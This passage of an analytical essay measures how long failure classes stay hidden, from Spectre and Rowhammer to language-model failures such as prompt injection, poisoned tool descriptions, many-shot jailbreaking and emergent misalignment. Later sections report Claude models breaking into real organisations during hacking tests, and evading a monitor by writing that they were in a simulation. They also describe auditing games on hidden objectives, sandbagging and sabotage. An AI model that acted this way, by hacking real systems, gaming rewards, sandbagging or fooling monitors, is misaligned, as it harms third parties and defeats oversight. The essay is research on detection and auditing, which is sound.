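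One classification first separates attacks by what makes the processor discard its work, which is a wrong prediction in Spectre and a fault, such as a forbidden read, in Meltdown. It then sorts Spectre attacks by which of four predictors the attacker misleads. Three of these predictors learn from earlier branches, and an attacker can train each in four ways, which makes twelve combinations. The training can happen inside the victim's program or the attacker's own, using either the victim's branch or another whose address the predictor confuses with it. Meltdown attacks are sorted by the type of fault and the permission setting involved.

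Canella and colleagues then wrote test programs and ran them on Intel, AMD and ARM chips. They found six new attacks:

- Four were new ways to train a predictor. Published attacks on the predictor behind Spectre variant 1 had used only one of the four methods, and the other three worked on all three makes of chip. The fourth new attack misled the predictor of jump destinations by using the victim's own jump.
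- Two were of the Meltdown type. One got around protection keys, which let a program restrict access to parts of its own memory. The other got around a hardware check that a position lies within a list, and it worked on AMD chips, which people had believed immune to such attacks.

Six other types of fault leaked nothing. After a division by zero, for example, the processor continued with zero as the result. Schneier reported seven new attacks when he wrote about the study in November 2018, but a later version of the paper lists six.

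The study shows how much one team could find by working through a table ten months after the first disclosure. But this method can only find attacks that fit the categories the team thought to include. Canella and colleagues listed memory, the cache and registers as places secrets could leak from, and Microarchitectural Data Sampling used buffers that were not on the list.

A practical attack also did not always follow soon after a gap was filled. Canella and colleagues warned that training a predictor with the victim's own jumps might defeat widely used defences, which only keep out predictions from other programs. The first practical attack of this kind, Branch Target Reuse, came in September 2026. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it targets software that generates code as it runs, including browsers and parts of the operating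 system. When such software replaces old code with new, the processor keeps its predictions for the old code, and these can send it to the wrong place in the new code.

### Attacks on the repairs

Many of the later attacks defeated a repair for an earlier one. Retpoline, the first major software defence against Spectre variant 2, replaced vulnerable jumps with return instructions, which normally use a different predictor. Retbleed showed in 2022 that an attacker could manipulate the predictions for returns too. On some Intel chips, the return predictor can run out of entries, and the processor then falls back on the jump predictor that retpoline was meant to avoid. By 2019, Canella and colleagues had already described this fallback and the kind of attack it allowed.

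Trujillo and Yan trace the later attacks and repairs on AMD chips. A repair called jmp2ret was introduced in 2022 to stop the Retbleed attack, and the Inception attack broke it in 2023. Its replacement, Safe RET, lasted until Trujillo and Yan's own attack in 2026. The repair before jmp2ret had held for about four years, jmp2ret held for about one, and Safe RET held for about three.

TONTOU exploits a condition that all these defences rely on, which is that the predictor stays clean after they clean or isolate it until the processor uses it. An ordinary program can set a timer to interrupt the kernel in that short gap, and the code that handles the interrupt can contaminate the predictor again. On an AMD Zen 2 machine with current defences, Trujillo and Yan read kernel memory at about 5.5 bytes a second. In five of ten attempts they located the file with the administrator's encrypted password,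 which took 18 minutes.

Intel's newer chips keep branch predictions for the kernel separate from those for other programs. In 2022, Branch History Injection got around this by manipulating the record of recent branches, which the kernel and other programs still shared. After Intel addressed that, Training Solo (2025) used branches inside the kernel to cause wrong predictions for other kernel branches, which the separation did not prevent.

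In November 2026, *SKYFALL* extended the 2025 Transient Scheduler Attacks on AMD chips. These chips use a short code computed from an address to predict where its data is in the cache. The earlier attacks used codes for the addresses that programs work with. SKYFALL showed that the chip also computes codes for physical addresses, and that the two kinds of code can match. Together with gaps in the 2025 repairs, these matches exposed data in virtual machines that are supposed to be safe even from the server's owner. The attacker must already control the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

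### Rowhammer's successors

Rowhammer has gone through similar rounds of repair and attack. Makers of DDR4, the generation of memory after the one in the 2014 study, built in a defence called Target Row Refresh, which tracks rows that a program activates often and refreshes their neighbours before bits flip. It can track only a few rows, so an attack called TRRespass overwhelmed it with decoys. Blacksmith then activated the rows next to its target more often than the decoys, and flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte. *ZenHammer* showed that similar attacks work on some DDR5 memory, according to *GPUHammer* (2025). Later attacks also flipped bits in DDR5 chips with built-in error correction.

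*GPUHammer* extended Rowhammer to the memory of graphics cards, which many companies use to run AI models. Nobody had studied this memory before because there were no open testing tools. The attack flipped only about 16 bits per gigabyte on an NVIDIA A6000 card, but that was enough to make an AI model less accurate. NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction, which repairs a single flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two.

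A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the same model of card. They found that the card merges repeated requests for the same data, which had weakened earlier attacks, and they worked out how to avoid this. They also found that the memory's defence acted only about once in 72 refresh intervals, so they could hammer the memory much harder in between.

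With that many flips, some blocks contain two or three at once. Error correction can miss three flips in the same block. It detects two, but the card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in the meantime. Lin and colleagues took control of a machine this way with error correction switched on.

### Schneier's forecast

In January 2018, Schneier predicted that more processor attacks would follow and that they would be worse than Spectre and Meltdown. He expected some to let attackers change or delete data and to be impossible to fix without throwing the devices away.

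He was clearly right about the number of attacks, but they have not obviously become worse. Meltdown read data almost 100,000 times as fast as TONTOU, although TONTOU had to overcome eight years of defences that Meltdown never faced. Most speculative-execution attacks still only read data. Rowhammer changes data, but it was public four years before his forecast.

Vendors have repaired most of the individual flaws without replacing the chips, but some repairs greatly reduce performance. The repair for Retbleed slowed some Intel processors by up to 39 percent. Schneier's pessimism is more justified for the class as a whole, since no repair has stopped new variants from appearing.

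### How soon protection arrives

Elovici and Rokach studied five kinds of attack and concluded that users may lack good protection for at least two to three years after a new class gets its name. They assumed that a product would appear at least a year after the first patent application, and did not measure protection directly.

Two to three years is a minimum even by the paper's own figures, since the median delay before the first patent application was five years, or six with the extra year. Patents are also a doubtful measure, because preventing some attacks, such as SQL injection, doesn't take a new product.

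Processor makers reacted faster to Spectre because they had seven months' notice, but their protection was patchy. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* reports that Google Chrome was the only ordinary program known to use a barrier that clears the predictor between programs. On some Intel chips, the barrier didn't work properly until a correction in 2024.

New designs can also lack protections that older ones have gained. RISC-V is an open design for processors that several companies now build. In August 2026, researchers showed that three commercial RISC-V chips were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants, as SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports. Software defences written for other processors don't carry over directly.

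### Old flaws or new ones?

The later attacks may have been possible before the first disclosure in 2018 drew attention to them, or new hardware and the repairs may have created them. Only attacks that were already possible in 2018 are evidence of how much the first disclosure left undiscovered.

Most of the evidence favours the first explanation. Eleven of the twelve attacks in the strict count affect at least some chips that were on sale before January 2018. The exception is Indirect Target Selection, whose oldest affected chips came out later in 2018. Downfall, published in 2023, works on Intel's Skylake processors from 2015. The graphics card attacks are even clearer evidence, because better technique alone raised the number of bit flips on the same model about 7,000-fold in a year.

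New hardware made some of the attacks possible. AMD's Zen 3 chips, released in late 2020, introduced a new way of predicting data, and AMD's researchers reported its risks in March 2021. FLOP, an attack published in January 2025, exploits a predictor in Apple's M3 chip from 2023. These lags of a few months and a little over a year are much shorter than Spectre's 22 years, probably because researchers now knew what to look for in a new predictor. New hardware has also contributed to Rowhammer, since the number of activations needed to flip a bit has fallen over time.

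Repairs rarely created entirely new vulnerabilities. The faulty Intel barrier left an old one in place. TONTOU's gap exists only because of a defence, but an attacker wouldn't need the gap without that defence. The limit on TCP challenges that Linux introduced in 2012 is still the clearest example of a repair that created a new vulnerability. More often, repairs changed which weaknesses were worth looking for. Chips already mispredicted returns before 2018, but attackers had little use for this while ordinary jumps were easier to exploit.

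January 2018 is still the right end date for the discovery of Spectre as a class, but people took longer to understand the danger. Skylake owners were exposed to Downfall for eight years before anyone published it, and the class was already well known for the last five. Half of the twelve attacks in the strict count were published at least five years after the first disclosure, and any new attack added to the count will raise that share.

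## Observed lags in deployed language models

Language models have not been in wide use long enough to have a lag like Spectre's. Outsiders could first download a large model in 2019 and build products on one in 2020, so no failure class can have stayed hidden in them for even eight years. Most of the well-known classes took between four months and two years to become public.

### Prompt injection

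On 11 June 2020, OpenAI gave selected companies access to its model GPT-3 through an API that takes in text and returns the model's continuation (OpenAI, 2020). Developers steered the model with a prompt, often a few examples of the task followed by the text to work on. A translation service, for instance, could paste each customer's sentence below its own examples and send everything to GPT-3 as one string.

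By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI dropped the waiting list that November (OpenAI, 2021). On 27 January 2022, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) announced models trained to follow instructions in prompts as the new default. Some customers had been testing these models for more than a year.

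The first known report of prompt injection came on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI that day and got a confirmation within half an hour. Preamble then kept the matter private for four months. On 5 September, some of its staff and a researcher at Tufts University submitted the paper *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). They asked GPT-3 to classify an item and added a sentence telling it to ignore that request and give a wrong answer. In their published example, the wrong answer became the model's first choice.

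Six days later, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 was supposed to translate a text but followed an instruction in the text instead, even when the prompt warned it about such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Goodside with making it public, but 5 September is the better date for the first public demonstration. Goodside could have read the paper before he posted, so the two discoveries may not have been independent.

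The lag in months depends heavily on the start date:

| Start date | To the private report (May 2022) | To the public paper (September 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| The API opens to selected companies (June 2020) | 23 | 27 |
| More than 300 applications use GPT-3 (March 2021) | 13 | 17 |
| The waiting list ends (November 2021) | 5 | 10 |
| Instruction-following models become the default (January 2022) | 3 | 7 |

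March 2021 fits the rules best as the start date, since June 2020 was only a private trial. The lag is then 13 months to the private report and 17 months to the public paper. Starting in January 2022 would treat training models to follow instructions as the enabling feature. That training made the attack easier, because a model that is good at following instructions will also follow an attacker's, but the attack doesn't require it. Selvi shows that an attacker can also hijack a model that works from examples by supplying examples of a different task.

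Branch and colleagues report that their added sentence also worked 42.5 percent of the time on BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. This could support an even earlier start, but BERT wasn't built to follow instructions and may simply have picked up a nearby word.

### Why nobody reported it sooner

Unlike Spectre, prompt injection needed no new technique. From the first day, anyone with access to GPT-3 could have found it by typing one sentence, and by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were building on the model.

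Developers could also have noticed the parallel with SQL injection, an older attack made possible by joining strings together. Willison was somewhat surprised that they built prompts the same way. OpenAI came close to hinting at the problem in January 2022, when it warned that models trained to follow instructions might be easier to misuse. But it was referring to users who ask for something harmful, not to text from strangers that a user's request might contain.

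The most likely explanation for the lag is that attackers had little to gain. A customer who tricks a translation service gets a bad translation, and many of the early applications let people attack only themselves. That changed quickly. On 15 September 2022, ten days after the paper appeared, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to make threats and reveal its own instructions. The comparable gap for SQL injection was fourteen months, from the article in *Phrack* to Forristal's break-in.

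In spring 2023, OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security risks, began work on one for language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, Steve Wilson wrote the first version alone over a weekend because no comprehensive resource existed. OWASP (2023) listed prompt injection first in its July draft. Paganini (2023), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*, reported that version 1.0 was out by 3 August, eleven months after the public paper. SQL injection took three to five years to get the same recognition.

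Ordinary programmers have been slower to understand prompt injection. In December 2025, David C found that even experienced web developers still did not understand it well. Prompt injection still ranks first in the 2026 edition of the OWASP list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

Prompt injection barely shows up in the usual records of software flaws. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories from 2025 and early 2026 that mentioned language models. They found no new type of coding mistake. They read 100 of the advisories closely and found that 18 involved prompt injection, but the official categories described only the faulty code, usually as a familiar kind of injection. No field in the advisories shows whether a model was involved. Someone who relied only on these categories would conclude that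 language models had introduced no new failure classes.

### Models that read web pages and tool descriptions

A hidden line in a job applicant's CV is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach the model through something it reads. Microsoft (2023) opened a limited preview of its Bing search engine with a built-in chat model on 7 February 2023. Sixteen days later, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described the attack and listed data theft and self-spreading injections among its possible results. By 1 March there was also a demonstration on Bing Chat itself, which Willison (2023) called "a really clever attack". A web page that the user had open could make the chat model try to get personal information from them.

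The lag was only sixteen days because people already knew about prompt injection. Willison gave the first hint in September 2022, five months before Bing Chat, when he warned about prompts that contain untrusted text. Lags for new processor predictors after 2018 were short for the same reason.

Poisoned tool descriptions are a later case. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside tools, each with a description that the model reads. In April 2025, the Swiss company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious tool's description could contain instructions that the user never sees. The lag is four months from the protocol's release, and less from its wide use, since few people had adopted it in the first weeks.

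### Six other classes

Language models memorise some of their training text, which attackers can extract. Nicholas Carlini described this danger in smaller models in 2018. In December 2020, thirteen months after OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, he and colleagues got the model to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training data, including people's names and phone numbers. ChatGPT seemed protected because it had been trained to respond as a conversation partner, which hid most of the memorised text. In November 2023, however, Milad Nasr, Carlini and others reported a way to bypass this training, which they had used to recover over 10,000 passages for about $200. They had found the weakness in July, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, and gave OpenAI 90 days to respond.

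A model's vocabulary of tokens is fixed before its main training. GPT-2's vocabulary, published in February 2019 and reused for GPT-3, included the usernames of some very active Reddit users. These tokens hardly occurred in the training text, so the models learned little about them. In February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT-3 couldn't repeat them and answered with evasions, insults or unrelated words. *February 2023 safety news* (Paleka, 2023) lists them as "unspeakable tokens". The vocabulary had been public for four years by then, and anyone could have tested each of its roughly 50,000 entries.

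**Many-shot jailbreaking** fills a very long input with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Anthropic published the attack in April 2024, eleven months after inputs of 100,000 tokens became available. Zeming Wei and colleagues had described a version with only a few examples in October 2023. Models had been learning from examples in the prompt since GPT-3, almost four years before Anthropic's publication.

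**Leaks from streamed replies.** Chat services send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece. In March 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University showed that an eavesdropper could use the sizes to reconstruct 29 percent of replies and infer the topic of 55 percent. ChatGPT had by then been streaming replies for fifteen months. Several companies then disguised the sizes, but in November 2025 Microsoft researchers could still recognise the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of the encrypted traffic on many services. Shuo Chen and colleagues had described similar side-channel leaks from web applications in 2010.

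**Emergent misalignment.** In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to give users insecure code without warning them also changed its answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The group found this by accident. OpenAI had let customers fine-tune its chat models since August 2023, and Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had shown that October that even harmless fine-tuning data could weaken a model's safety training. But when Betley's group asked other researchers to judge a list of possible results before publication, those researchers found the real ones very surprising.

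**Subliminal learning.** In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published an experiment in which they gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model also developed the preference, though the lists contained only numbers. The preference transferred only when both models had started from the same base model. The start of the lag is very uncertain, because developers had already been training models on their own outputs for some time. Meta described doing this for Llama 2, released in July 2023, which is an early example among widely used models.

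### The lags compared

Lags run to the first public demonstration. The figures in brackets show how far other defensible start dates would move them.

| Failure class | Enabling feature and start date | First public hint | First public demonstration | Recognition | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Applications that add outside text to a prompt (March 2021) | September 2022 | September 2022 | 2023 | 17 (7–27) |
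| Indirect prompt injection | Chat models that read web pages (February 2023) | September 2022 | February 2023 | 2023 | Under 1 |
| Extraction of training data | Large public models trained on web text (November 2019) | 2018 | December 2020 | 2023 | 13 (13–22) |
| Tokens that cause strange behaviour | A vocabulary chosen separately from the training text (February 2019) | None known | February 2023 | 2023 | 48 (32–48) |
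| Many-shot jailbreaking | Inputs of 100,000 tokens (May 2023) | October 2023 | April 2024 | 2024 | 11 (11–46) |
| Leaks from streamed replies | Chat replies sent piece by piece (November 2022) | 2010 | March 2024 | 2024 | 15 |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | A common standard for tools (November 2024) | 2023 | April 2025 | 2025 | 4 |
| Emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning of chat models by customers (August 2023) | October 2023 | February 2025 | 2025 | 18 (6–38) |
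| Subliminal learning | Training on a related model's output (July 2023) | None known | July 2025 | Unclear | 24 |

The median lag across these nine cases is 15 months. Using the latest defensible start date for each case lowers it to 11 months, and using the earliest raises it to 24. Excluding indirect injection and poisoned tool descriptions, which are arguably variants of prompt injection, gives a median of 17 months. One to two years is therefore a fair summary.

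The median lag of these nine classes isn't a fair estimate for failure classes in general, because the nine are famous, datable cases and not a random sample. Someone else might add the role-playing tricks that got around ChatGPT's safety training within days of its release, which would lower the median, or drop the strange tokens as a curiosity. A more serious problem is that the sample leaves out classes nobody has found, which are the ones with the longest lags.

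There is also no entry from 2026. Discoveries may have continued, since people can take a year or more to agree that a finding is a new class. The year's most serious known failures included break-ins by Anthropic's models, which Anthropic regards as severe cases of problems it had already described.

### Failures that need no attacker

Six of the nine classes need an attacker, and their median lag is 12 months. The other three come from training, can affect ordinary users, and had lags of 18, 24 and 48 months. Three cases are very few, and measuring the lag for emergent misalignment from GPT-4o, which showed it more strongly than older models, would cut that lag to six months. But there are reasons to expect classes that come from training to take longer to find. People attack new products for fun, money or reputation, and they know at once when they have succeeded. Finding that training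 on bad code also changes what a model says about humanity brings no such reward, and a user who sees one odd answer will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

Developers can sometimes catch such failures much sooner, because they can watch the training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. This was a sign of reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task properly. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared and lost three days of training.

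Anthropic also missed reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in its training. In spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks as faulty. Automatic monitors had caught some faulty tasks before they did more harm, but reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

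Biased reasoning was present in released models for over a year before Anthropic measured it properly. Anthropic uses the term for a model interpreting evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with its task. In 2026, after the break-ins, the company wrote twelve test scenarios and ran them on its models back to the Claude 4 family of May 2025. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, most of the older models had a median score between 5 and 7, and the two newest scored 1. Anthropic had described milder cases before but had not been tracking the behaviour closely, so the newest models improved partly by luck, as a side effect of changes made for other reasons.

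### Events that nobody noticed

A failure class can be well known while a particular instance of it goes unnoticed. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills, and nobody, including the organisations, knew for months.

The tests were exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that built the exercises, it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed in three of them:

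- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used a password or key from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
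- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.

The earliest of these runs dated from April. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the next day it had found all three incidents. The oldest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the malicious package, but nobody had traced it to a language model.

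The review also missed a case. It relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. They included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic had spent part of that time searching for such incidents.

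Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Too little monitoring explains most of the delay. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests were over. But checking more transcripts might not have been enough. When Anthropic later tried one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that as true. When the model's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

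Understanding what had happened took even longer. On 30 July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently believed their surroundings were simulated. By September it had changed its view. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

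Anthropic's earlier tests did not detect this failure because none of them combined mixed signals about what was real with a task that had no legitimate solution. When the company built a test that did, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs. The test is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the figure is little evidence of how the model behaves in normal use, but it shows that the failure was easy to reproduce once someone thought of the right conditions.

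Anthropic could date the January break-in only because it had kept the transcripts. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may not keep transcripts, so a similar break-in there might never be dated.

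## Experiments with planted flaws and timed searches

Researchers who plant a flaw can count failed searches as well as successful ones. They can also set a time limit and decide what each searcher may use.

### Fault seeding

Software engineers plant faults to estimate how many natural ones a program still contains. Suppose they add 20 faults before testing begins, without telling the testers what they are. The testers find 10 of them, along with 30 natural faults. If natural faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the testers have found about half of those too:

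`30 × 20 / 10 = 60`

About 30 natural faults therefore remain. In a larger example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 natural ones, which gives an estimate of 300 natural faults, with 81 still in the program. The planted faults serve the same purpose as the marked fish in capture-recapture, and *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) compares the efficiency of the two methods.

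The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that natural and planted faults are equally hard to find. If each natural fault in the first example is only half as likely to be found as a planted one, the 30 found are a quarter of the total, so the program had 120 natural faults and 90 remain instead of 30. An engineer who invents faults will tend to think of familiar mistakes, which testers also know to look for. If the testers found all 20 planted faults, the formula would give an estimate of zero remaining natural faults, even if the program contained a hundred of a kind that nobody had thought of.

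### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a flaw in a language model by training it to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

It is encouraging that three of the four teams succeeded, but four is a small sample, and nobody can play the same game twice once they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for an agent that could chat with the same model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and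 often failed because it stuck with an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

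### Concealed and open misbehaviour

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could recognise sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. They prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless, though some of the harmless ones had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. Including harmless models let the researchers count false alarms as well as misses.

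A team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. The team suspected all three harmless models and was confident that the only model fit for release was one that was in fact sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models, the team had two right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin.

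Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic got a much better result in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, they trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent tested all five in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and classified every model correctly.

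The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost among thousands of transcripts, many showing milder misbehaviour. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for suspicious behaviour.

A difference in concealment is probably the main reason two hours were enough here when 240 person-hours were not enough for Taylor's team. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did and sometimes stated their intentions outright, whereas Taylor and colleagues had built their models to fool the auditors. Catching open sabotage is therefore weak evidence that an audit would catch a model that hides its behaviour.

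### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test, planting 14 behaviours in 56 models. One model flatters its users, another quietly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third criticises AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

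With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many different prompts, raised this to 58.0 percent. Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered almost as much. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger models would probably do better.

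### How long safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has timed searches for weaknesses that nobody planted. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in the first model and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. They found one in every system they tested.

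The attack on the first model used a weakness that was already public, while the attack on the second required finding a new one. This difference accounts for some of the 40-fold increase.

Other safeguards had improved much less. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's tests, Davies (2025) said that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Models that anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not clearly harder to break, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack.

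In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The two tests involved different developers' safeguards or different kinds of request, and the institute doesn't name the earlier models, so this result doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving after the seven-hour test.

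The research organisation FAR.AI measures cost instead of time. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke two of four leading models for under $300 each and found no universal jailbreak for the other two below an estimated $14,000. That figure is only a minimum cost for breaking those two, just as the current age of a still-secret flaw is only a minimum for how long it will stay hidden.

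All these figures measure how long it takes to find another example of a known attack class. The testers knew that safeguards can be broken and what a success would look like. One typed sentence was enough to demonstrate prompt injection, but nobody did so in public until September 2022, 27 months after the first companies got access to GPT-3. A class can stay hidden for a long time because nobody is looking for it, even if the search would take only a few hours.

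### Access, tools and effort

More access helped, although the evidence comes from only a few games. Taylor's team caught the sandbagging model it had trusted most only after the team could train the models. Interpretability tools and the search through the training data were key to how Anthropic's agent found the hidden objective. Outside auditors rarely have either. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that outside auditors can generally only exchange text with a model before its release. So an outside audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety than the success rates of a developer's own auditors would suggest.

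The right tool can make an obscure behaviour easy to find. In one version of the model that criticised AI regulation, the AuditBench agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 15 of 16 with either of two tools that generated prompts automatically. But agents often used their tools badly. They never tried one simpler tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents that could read summaries of earlier test conversations asked roughly a third as many questions of their own, and their overall success rate fell to 30.9 percent. Interpretability tools helped on the easier models, but on average they made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly against confessing.

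Adding agents or time helped less than one might expect. Anthropic needed many agents to reach 42 percent, though four independent attempts with a 13 percent chance each would include at least one success 43 percent of the time. This suggests that the agents tended to miss the objective for the same reasons, or that the right answer was lost when their findings were combined. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors' chance of rating a sabotaged research record as more suspicious than an honest one rose only from 51 percent after 30 minutes to 59 percent after 90. No auditor even partly identified 16 of the 33 planted flaws.

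A time limit can still decide the outcome when auditors have a method that works. Taylor's team ran out of time before it could train one of its models at all. Later analysis suggested that more training would have corrected two of the team's answers, bringing its total to four correct out of five, though by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

Extrapolating from any of these rates would be a mistake. If auditors find a fifth of the planted flaws in an hour, they won't necessarily find the rest in another four, because the first fifth were probably the easiest to find.

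### Flaws that somebody had already imagined

Researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. Nobody could have tested auditors on emergent misalignment in 2023, because researchers discovered it later, by accident. Experiments with planted flaws can measure how often auditors miss a known kind of problem, but they can't directly measure how long an unknown kind would stay hidden.

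The auditors also know that there may be something to find, and often roughly what. In one of the tests by Cywiński and colleagues, the auditor knows that the secret is the user's gender, so it would be right half the time by guessing. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), AI auditors know that they are looking for some kind of preference, though not for what. Staff who check a real model get no such hint. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks. But people who expect a flaw may also see one where there is none, as Taylor's team did with the three harmless models.

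Even for a familiar kind of flaw, a planted example may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted flaws may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of it. But such training can also damage a model in ways that hide the flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, took 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, for instance about which cars to buy, and planted the same rules by a gentler method. The more this improved a model's general abilities, the better one interpretability tool became at revealing its rule. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours help as much with natural ones.

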